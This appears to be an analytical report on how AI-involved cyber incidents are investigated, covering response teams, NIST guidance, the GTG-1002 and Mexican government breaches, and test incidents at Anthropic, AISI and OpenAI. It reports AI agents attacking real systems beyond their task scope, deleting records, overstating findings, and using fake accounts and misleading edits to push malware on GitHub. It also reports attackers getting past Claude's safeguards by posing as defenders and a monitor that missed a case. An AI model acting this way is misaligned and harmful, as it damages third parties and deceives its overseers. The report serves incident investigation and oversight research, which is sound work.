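The developer would start by securing the logs, recording the exact versions of the model and the test, and pausing access where it could. Its staff would write down what they had observed before choosing an explanation. They would then try to reproduce the behaviour and consider ordinary explanations, such as a faulty log or a model that had repeated its training data. The developer has the fastest access to the evidence but also the strongest reasons to want a reassuring explanation, so it could not certify its own account as final. An independent evaluator would need secure access to the evidence and the standing to dispute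 the developer's interpretation.

The preliminary report would separate observations from inferences, rank the competing explanations, give a confidence level for each conclusion and record any disagreement among the investigators. More specialists would then assess how serious the behaviour was and whether it could spread. They would advise the accountable officials, who would decide whether to halt the model or warn other developers. By the third day, rumours would make some public statement hard to avoid. The public would learn whether access was paused and who was investigating, but details of a dangerous technique would go only to those who needed them.

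This would not work if the parties first met during the emergency, so the proposal calls for the developer, the evaluator, the officials and the bodies that oversee them to agree in advance on when to report, how to communicate securely and who makes which decision. Forrester recommends a smaller version that a company could adopt by itself. Before testing a model's hacking ability, the company would name an owner for any incident, set the conditions for stopping the test, and prepare procedures for keeping evidence and notifying outsiders.

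The events of July give this idea some support. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, and METR's researchers began work on the evening of 29 July. With an agreement already in place, the researchers might have arrived before 23 July, when OpenAI locked away the weights for that family of models and reported that all work with them had been shut down. They could at least have asked OpenAI to arrange a safe rerun of the main model, which they never had the chance to use.

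However, a 72-hour plan would not have helped with the longer delay before that. If the 72 hours are counted from the breach on 11 July, they passed without either company knowing that it needed the other. A link between experts only helps once someone has recognised the event, so it can't replace better training for the people who read the alerts.

An investigation also needs an independent evaluator. Only three outside researchers examined the transcripts in July and August, so even if the experts exist, there could be too few of them to handle several requests in the same week.

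### Carnegie Mellon's response team

Carnegie Mellon University's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) brings together experts in cybersecurity, AI and machine learning from across the university, according to the founding announcement by the university's Software Engineering Institute. The institute, which also founded the first computer emergency response team, leads AISIRT. The team began partial operations in August 2023 and was fully operational that October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024).

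AISIRT is structured like an ordinary computer security response team. A team lead explains technical matters to those affected. The other members include system and database administrators, network engineers, AI practitioners and people who study attackers. The team calls in specialists from the university and its partners when needed. Besides responding to incidents, AISIRT looks for vulnerabilities in AI systems, manages the ones it finds and tracks new threats.

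After about six months, the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing security processes are mature enough to build on. They also found that AI systems' complexity makes triage and diagnosis harder, and that tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

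Their experience supports a joint team, though for a somewhat different job. AISIRT concentrates on weaknesses in AI systems that matter to defence and national security. In the Hugging Face case, the flaws in the package store would have been closer to its usual work than the agents' decision to exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine lists no role for someone who studies what models are trying to do, although an outside specialist could fill that gap.

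More recently, AISIRT has been helping to review reports of flaws in AI products. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system for reporting such flaws. Some reports go to an older platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities, where AISIRT reviews them with the university's long-established coordination centre. The university therefore does not have to build a separate process for AI, but reviewing a reported flaw is different from responding to a breach in progress.

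### The two NIST workstreams

NIST has divided the subject by type of incident. In its AI Action Plan, the US government asked NIST to include AI in the standards, response plans and technical equipment of incident response teams. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the plan in *AI Incident Management* at NIST's workshop on 14 May.

One workstream covers attacks on AI, such as stealing a model or planting instructions in its input, and will update existing cybersecurity guidance. The other covers misuse and malfunction, where an AI system causes harm, and will produce recommendations focused on national security and public safety. Raunak and Cihon describe AI as the object of the incident in the first workstream and the subject in the second. Their examples of misuse include a state that runs hacking operations through many accounts with an AI provider. Reward hacking, in which a model gets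 a good score without doing the task as intended, counts as a malfunction.

The Hugging Face breach fits both categories. It was a malfunction for OpenAI, in which reward hacking played a major part, and for Hugging Face it was an attack on infrastructure that hosts AI models, which is a type of incident Raunak and Cihon list under attacks on AI. The two companies might therefore follow different guidance while comparing evidence about the same agents, and an investigator from either company would need to know both sets of guidance. A breach of a single company might also seem too minor for recommendations about national security and public safety to apply.

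Raunak and Cihon asked the workshop whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were really any different, so NIST had not settled in May whether investigating them required a separate expertise. The voluntary practices it published with the NSA and CISA in October bring security and safety closer together. They define a "control incident" by what agents do to escape their operator's limits, so a responder who followed this definition would not have to decide first whether security or safety staff should handle the case.

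### A profession, a joint team or extra training

There is little evidence on how to prepare people for this work. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). Participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that goes wrong in a high-stakes setting. SANS's readiness check, which it describes as a guide for teams rather than an audit, asks whether they have rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week and whether their plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test. These exercises could expose a missing phone number or an unclear chain of command, but neither organisation compares how trained and untrained teams perform.

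A fair comparison would not be hard to set up. Organisers could give the same recorded incident to a group of responders, a group of alignment researchers, a mixed group and a group of people trained in both fields, then measure how long each took to contain it and how many of its conclusions were wrong. If the mixed group did no better than the responders on containment, that would count against sending alignment researchers to every incident. If the people trained in both fields did much better than the mixed group, that would be a good argument for a new profession.

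That argument is weak for now. A profession needs enough cases to keep its members in practice, and a breach on the scale of July's is still unusual. Training and standards also take years to establish, while the tools change within months. Someone who trained in 2024 to investigate chatbots would have learned little about how hundreds of agents cooperate through a package store.

Extra training suits most organisations better than a separate specialism. Responders can learn to preserve an agent's prompts and tool records, to treat its explanations with suspicion, and to escalate when it acts outside its task. They don't need to learn to search training data that their company will never have. Alignment researchers who may join an investigation should learn to preserve evidence and to check a transcript against logs that the agent could not alter.

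Companies that train advanced models need a joint team as well. Only they have the training records, and they regularly have to decide whether to restart a model. OpenAI is drafting a protocol that would bring security and safety staff into each response to misalignment. The joint team should include an alignment researcher on call at weekends and someone outside the project who can refuse to restart the model.

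## Forensic evidence on attacks by people using AI

Hugging Face could compare its account of the July breach with OpenAI's because OpenAI came forward. When a person directs the AI, the operator is the attacker and normally keeps the transcripts hidden, so investigators have to work from other records. The model's provider may have the prompts and outputs, the affected organisation may have logs, and occasionally someone obtains the attacker's own files.

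Two large cases show how much the choice of records matters. Anthropic studied an espionage campaign by examining how the attackers used its model, Claude. Gambit Security, an Israeli security company, reconstructed a breach of Mexican government bodies from material the attacker left behind.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic spent ten days mapping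 the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

Anthropic held the usage records, and its threat intelligence team analysed them with a lot of help from Claude. Anthropic published a 13-page report that names no affected organisation and reproduces no prompts or log entries. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* gets even a basic number wrong, opening with the claim that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which is roughly the number it targeted.

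Successful intrusions are hard to count from a provider's records because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. A transcript in which Claude reports entering a database is therefore weak evidence that it did, unless the target's own log confirms it. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but does not explain how.

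The prompts are also unreliable because the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. Investigators in the Hugging Face case could treat the agents' instructions as a fair record of what OpenAI wanted, but GTG-1002's instructions were deceptive, so an investigator had to infer the real purpose from other evidence, such as the choice of targets.

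### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic claims that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. It bases this on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen information itself, because explaining it to a human reader would have produced more text.

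This is good evidence that software was driving the model, but it does not establish what percentage of the work the AI did. Anthropic never defines a unit of tactical work, and it switches between the AI's share of "tactical operations" and people's share of "total effort". In one of its two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People therefore did between about 1% and 14% of the work by time in these examples. Their share of the decisions was probably much larger, because they approved the move from scouting to exploitation and chose what to steal.

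The percentage also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework that fed tasks to Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. That estimate may be a more useful description of the AI's contribution, though outsiders can't check it either.

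A more basic problem is that Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. Anthropic's records would not show any work the attackers did by hand or with another company's model. A provider can count what its own model did, but it can't calculate the model's share of the work without knowing how much was done in total.

### The missing indicators of compromise

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (IOCs). Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that it did not contain "a single IOC". BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical details and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

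The complaint is accurate, as the full report contains no attacker addresses, domain names or file fingerprints. Klein responded in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. An organisation without such an agreement could not search its old logs for the group. Anthropic notified the victims it knew about, but it may not have known about all of them.

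Beaumont also argued that the attackers used off-the-shelf methods that existing security tools already detect. If he is right, defenders lost less from the missing indicators than the complaint suggests. Anthropic may also have had a good reason to withhold them, since the group could have used them to work out how Anthropic recognised it. But Klein said only that the company did not want to share them with the general public.

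Indicators would not have shown how much of the work Claude did. A network address can link two intrusions to the same intruder, but it can't show whether a person or a model chose the next command. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wanted to see material that could show this, such as prompts, code samples, failures and the number of times people had to intervene. Some of this material would help other attackers, so Anthropic would do better to show it to a vetted reviewer than to publish it.

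The attribution to China rests on unpublished records too. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to be inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government had yet publicly corroborated the finding. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. The group may instead have wanted the most capable tool.

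Anthropic has a commercial interest in an account in which its model does the work of ten hackers and its staff catch the people using it. But the account also includes attackers persuading Claude to bypass its safeguards, which is unflattering to the company. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for someone else to examine the records, and so far there is no public sign that anyone has.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

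Gambit Security published a blog post about the Mexican breach on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and* (2026). Between December 2025 and mid-February, the intruder used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government bodies. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* lists the federal tax authority, the National Electoral Institute and the state government of Jalisco among those affected.

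Gambit worked from materials it recovered from the attacker. AI Era's wiki page *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a weaker source than the press reports, adds that Dragos, an industrial security company, helped with a part of the case that concerned a water utility.

An attacker's files can contain evidence that a provider's records lack. If they include the AI sessions as well as the commands, they can show in one place what the person and several models did. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have seen all of this operation from its own accounts. The same problem arises in a case mentioned by Mexico Business News. According to Amazon's threat intelligence analysts, a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate network devices in over 55 countries.

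Gambit found that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. This figure is better defined than Anthropic's because an investigator can count commands, including those the attacker typed. It also fits the summary in Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026), which describes a mixture of manual work and AI-assisted automation.

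The share of commands that an AI ran doesn't measure how much of the work it did. If an attacker types one command that opens a tax database and Claude then runs nine that list its tables, Claude has run 90% of the commands, even though the attacker found the way in. Failed attempts also count, so an agent that fails often would get a higher percentage than an efficient one. And if GPT-4.1 analysed stolen data without sending any commands, the count would leave out its contribution. The two percentages therefore don't show that AI played a larger part in GTG-1002 than in Mexico.

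Published accounts of the breach's scale differ slightly. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026), from early March, lists at least ten affected organizations, including a financial institution. The later count of nine may exclude that institution. Live Science attributes the breach to a small group, while SC Media and Expert Insights describe a single hacker.

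Outsiders can check whether some of the totals are plausible. The reported theft includes 195 million identities and tax records, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure must include companies, dead people, duplicates or more than one record per person. At 150 gigabytes, the data averages about 770 bytes per record, enough for a name, an address and a few tax fields. The reported size is therefore plausible if the records were short, but this doesn't establish that the theft happened.

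| | GTG-1002 | Mexican government breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records analysed | Use of Claude, held by Anthropic | Materials recovered from the attacker |
| Who analysed them | Anthropic | Gambit, reportedly with Dragos on one part |
| What they published | A 13-page report without indicators | A blog post and a technical report |
| AI's reported share | 80–90% of tactical work | About 75% of remote commands |
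| What an outsider can check | Whether the claims fit together | Whether the totals are plausible |
| Records that could confirm it | Logs of the organisations attacked | Agencies' logs; Anthropic's and OpenAI's account records |

The reported figures all come from Gambit, a security vendor that gained worldwide attention from the case. The agencies could check the figures by comparing their own logs with a sample of the commands in Gambit's files. An agency's denial without such a comparison would be weak evidence, because the agency might have missed the intrusion or want to avoid embarrassment. Like Anthropic's records, Gambit's files also need checking because Claude may have reported successes to the attacker that never happened.

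### Inferring AI use from the affected organisation's records

Most affected organisations will never see the attacker's files or the provider's records. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* raises the question of whether an organisation could even notice an attacker's use of AI. An investigator who has only the organisation's logs must infer AI use from the intruder's behaviour, and each clue can also be explained without AI.

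Speed is the most obvious clue that an attacker used AI, but conventional programs are fast too. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measured how long criminals who break into a network take to hand it over to a second group. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the drop to better preparation, as the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. An investigator who treated a 22-second gap as a sign of AI would often be wrong.

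The timing of an attack and the tools used are weak evidence of whether an AI agent was involved. The people behind GTG-1002 kept office hours, and their agent mostly did too, although an agent can work through the night. GTG-1002 also relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs for security testing, which leave similar traces whether a person or an AI agent runs them.

Mistakes may be more revealing. Claude invented findings, so an agent like it might try to log in to accounts that never existed, or repeat a failed attempt with a slightly different explanation in a code comment. At Hugging Face, the agents' commentary ended up in the logs. But people also guess account names, and comments in the style of a language model suggest only that a model wrote the code, because a person can paste AI-written code into a network without giving an agent any control.

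The strongest evidence is a direct trace of a model being used on the affected machine. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a case in which attackers tampered with a software package, and people who installed it also received QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials. QUIETVAULT checked whether the machine had AI command-line tools and, if so, gave them a prepared prompt to search for configuration files. An investigator who finds that prompt in the program can be confident that the attacker meant to use AI. Logs from QUIETVAULT or the AI tool might show whether the tool ran the prompt. But the AI did only one search and ordinary code did the rest of the theft, so an AI agent did not run the intrusion.

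How strongly the weaker clues point to AI depends heavily on the share of intrusions that involve it. Suppose that AI agents run 50 of every 1,000 intrusions, and that 40 of those 50 show a suspicious mixture of speed and odd errors, but so do 95 of the other 950, because of fast scripts and careless people. AI agents would then have run only 40 of the 135 intrusions that show the pattern, or about 30%. These numbers are invented, but nobody has published real ones, so an investigator can't turn the clues into a reliable probability.

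The logs often contain too little even for this. Kutscher warns that network devices such as routers store little data, and that some intruders stay for nearly 400 days while many organisations delete their logs after 90. The records of the break-in are then gone before anyone looks. An investigator with a suspicion and good timestamps can do better by asking AI providers whether an account was sending matching commands at those times. This works only if the investigator guesses the right provider and the provider is willing to answer.

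### What the yearly casework reports contain

Response firms such as Mandiant see far more intrusions than anyone else. Mandiant's yearly report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but its one-page section on AI gives no figure for the percentage of intrusions that involved AI. Some of that page covers other matters, such as attackers who steal credentials for AI applications or use AI as a theme for their bait.

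Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. This is compatible with GTG-1002. An agent can carry out most of a breach that was possible only because somebody failed to fix a known flaw, and Mandiant could reasonably attribute that breach to the failure. Without a definition of "direct result", readers can't tell how many breaches with substantial AI involvement would be consistent with Mandiant's judgement.

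Google, which owns Mandiant, sells both AI models and security services that use AI, so it could gain from either understating or overstating the threat.

Verizon's report covers more cases, with more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contribute data, including forensic firms, insurers and the police. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party obtained data, so an incident in which an AI agent broke in but took nothing would not qualify. The report's seven categories of action include hacking, malware and error, but there is no category for AI, so an intrusion run entirely by an agent would presumably be classified as hacking.

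Verizon based the section on AI on a different and much smaller dataset, covering 793 users whom Anthropic had sanctioned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example of existing malware, so these attackers mostly used AI for techniques that defenders already knew about. The data covers people who misused Claude and doesn't measure how many of the 22,000 breaches involved AI.

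The two sets of data did not match where Verizon could compare them. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but its share of initial break-ins in Verizon's own cases had barely changed in several years. Among Mandiant's cases, email phishing fell from 14% in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Attackers evidently ask AI for help with phishing, but the help may not get them into more companies. The help could also have worked mainly against individuals, whom Verizon doesn't cover.

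*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a longer analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. Two of its three authors supplied Verizon with the Anthropic data, so it does not independently confirm Verizon's section. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may over-represent more active or careless attackers. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between machines inside a network. For most of the rest, the study gives much better evidence of preparation than of any completed breach.

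The study reports that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The rating also includes potential impact, so an account can score highly without a known victim.

Security firms commonly use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to classify what intruders do. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet its 30 techniques looked much like those of dozens of medium-risk users. The catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack by itself. A response firm could therefore investigate such a case thoroughly and classify it correctly, but its statistics would still omit the AI's role.

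### Percentages that measure something else

Verizon's report found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI, but some press coverage described these breaches as involving AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), states that 31% of breaches start this way "in an AI world". Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) called them AI-related in its headline, and Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* said that AI had helped hackers in 31% of recent breaches.

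IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) claims to measure AI-driven attacks and reports a 56% increase. According to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, more than one in four organisations experienced an attack that used AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) instead reports this as one in four data breaches being carried out with AI. The two statements differ because an organisation can experience an attack without suffering a breach.

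Impersonation with deepfakes (faked voices or video) was one of the two leading types in IBM's count. A criminal who uses a cloned voice to talk an employee out of a password has used AI, but a person may have carried out the whole break-in, so IBM's category is much wider than AI-involved breaches. IBM also sells AI and security products, and it advertises savings of $1.93 million for organisations that use AI extensively in their security on the same page.

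The data are also old for such a fast-moving subject, and neither set covers 2026. Verizon's cases end in October 2025, before the Mexican breach began. Mandiant's end in December 2025, so they could include at most the first days of that breach.

Response firms could produce a more useful figure from their existing work by recording, for each case, whether they looked for AI involvement, what they found, and whether the logs were good enough to tell. Suppose a firm found direct evidence of an AI agent in 3% of its cases, ruled one out in 17% and could not tell in the other 80%. The true share of cases involving an AI agent would be between 3% and 83%. That range is very wide, but it would give readers a better idea of the state of the evidence than a single percentage.

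## Public evidence on breaches by AI companies' and testers' own agents

An organisation that runs its own agents has their transcripts, so it doesn't have to infer from an intruder's speed or mistakes whether an AI was involved, but it has to read the transcripts to find out. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records in July 2026, and it found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April (Willison, 2026).

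OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all found their cases in tests. Mondaq notes that the agents ran with reduced safeguards or under unusually permissive conditions, and that none of the events took place in ordinary commercial use. The lack of commercial cases may partly reflect where people have looked. Testers keep transcripts because they need them to score a model, while a business that uses an agent to answer email may keep very few records.

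### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and a fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The same testing partner built all the exercises, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies it as Irregular. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. They stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

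- **Claude Opus 4.6.** In January, an early version of this model broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7.** In four separate runs, the model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
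- **An internal research model.** It got into unrelated third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been lucky.
- **Claude Mythos 5.** The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most people install software written in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that deliberately test new packages in isolation, but one leaked credentials that the model used to enter the firm's live database.

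The affected organisations seem to have noticed very little. CyberScoop reports that two of the first three had not detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that none had detected it, and that Anthropic had not yet contacted one of them at the time of publication. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected but hasn't named them, so outsiders can't ask to see their logs.

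Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found breaches in six of them, or one in 23,500. Agents at AISI went outside their task in 10 of 122 runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted every hacking test in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, including many that may never have had a working connection, while AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access.

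The search also missed a set of transcripts, including the January case. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR's outside review, before the review began. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

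Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of a search. A method that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, a belief often stated in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on those statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

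The main evidence comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual tool results from the incident and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

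Anthropic then replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet connection was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. Only an outright statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

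In another experiment, Anthropic reminded the model that it could touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have led it to continue despite the instruction.

These results are a good reason to rerun a model as well as read its transcript, since reading alone had led Anthropic to a more reassuring conclusion. The results are limited because language models graded most of the answers, and in longer replays another copy of Claude invented the results of the model's actions. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, and the experiment with added signs of a real connection is such a comparison.

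It is still hard to tell whether Mythos 5 knowingly exceeded its limits. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript soon after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of the model's answers acknowledged that it might affect real systems. By the time the model published the package, almost none did. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading. The decision to create the package is therefore stronger evidence of a misalignment incident than the upload is.

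Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably did, but a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. METR's AI analysts had similarly been too trusting of OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic searched its training data for a root cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find a single one. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, which covers about 1,880 actions, so anyone can check whether the model acknowledged signs that the situation was real as rarely as reported. Repeating the replays would require access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners.

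### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

AISI discovered its case while the agents were still running. On the morning of 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

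The test involved seven models on two simulated networks. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models stayed within the test in all 44 of their runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that when another user flagged the code as malicious, the agent claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while replacing the harmful part with a new version.

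The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, so the final page could have misled an investigator who saw only that version. GitHub's own records of the edits would be better evidence.

The runs were not independent. One agent left account credentials and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them, so a single agent's decision may have raised the number of runs in which something went wrong. The 21% figure describes what happened over those four days better than it predicts how often Mythos 5 would misbehave if each agent worked alone.

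It is uncertain how many of the 19 actions would count as AI-involved breaches, because most were only attempts, AISI had allowed internet access, and GitHub lets anyone propose a change to a public project. Mondaq's article suggests that breach of GitHub's terms may be the most immediate legal issue in AISI's case, and applies the laws on unauthorised access only to OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases. An attempt can still be worth investigating, since a later one could succeed if a single maintainer is careless.

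AISI's test was also flawed because, in some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went outside the test in runs where they had what they needed.

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). AISI edited a summary of Mythos 5's actions so far to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, then gave it to the model. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that an attack would cause harm and then went ahead.

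Anthropic replayed the case from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

This episode is the closest to a cross-check among the cases Anthropic and AISI reported. AISI designed the faulty test and had an interest in blaming the model, while Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test. Yet Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", which makes that conclusion more believable. Anthropic's claim that other models do better needs more checking, because it helps the company sell them.

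In Anthropic's PyPI experiments on Mythos 5, a blunt statement that the system was real stopped the model from taking its original route, but in AISI's experiments on the same model, clear statements in the summary had no effect. The position of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement appeared in the latest result the model had read, and Anthropic found in its other experiment that reminders become less effective within a few turns.

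### Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

The Indian Express also lists Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. The Meta and Google cases arose in tests run by Irregular, which also ran Anthropic's tests. Kumari links the case involving Meta's Muse Spark model to weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. In *They went out of scope, together*, a post for a security vendor, Potter likewise treats the disclosures as a pattern that should change how companies design containment.

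A shared testing partner, Irregular, makes that pattern harder to interpret. If several developers used environments with the same fault, their cases would be good evidence that different models attack real systems when they can reach them, but poor evidence of how often test environments fail. Irregular's configuration records could show whether the cases had a common cause.

In Australia, an agent entered a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. Evidence can be lost during a delay that long. Mandiant's casework shows that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, and an organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save its record of the entry.

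### Who produced the evidence

The table compares Anthropic's and AISI's cases with the Hugging Face breach, which has the fullest public record. Each delay is the time from the agent's first known action to the operator's public disclosure.

| | Anthropic, January case | Anthropic, first three cases | AISI | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who discovered it | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's security team | Each company separately |
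| Who wrote the account | Anthropic | Anthropic | AISI, later also Anthropic | OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR |
| Affected organisation's own account | Organisation unnamed | Organisations unnamed | GitHub confirmed a breach of its terms to AISI | Yes, in detail |
| Raw records outsiders could see | METR, by agreement | Public transcript of one run; METR, by agreement | Excerpts of the agents' reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, seen by three researchers |
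| Delay | 221–251 days | 91–120 days for the earliest | 10 days | 10 days |

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed quickly once they knew what had happened. Anthropic published its first three cases little more than a week after OpenAI's announcement. Most of Anthropic's delay came before it started looking for incidents, so a disclosure deadline that runs from when a company discovers an incident would have done little to shorten that delay.

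Hugging Face is the only affected organization that has published a detailed reconstruction. For Anthropic's cases, the public has to rely on the operator's description of the damage, including its belief that all 15 systems that installed the PyPI package belonged to security firms.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

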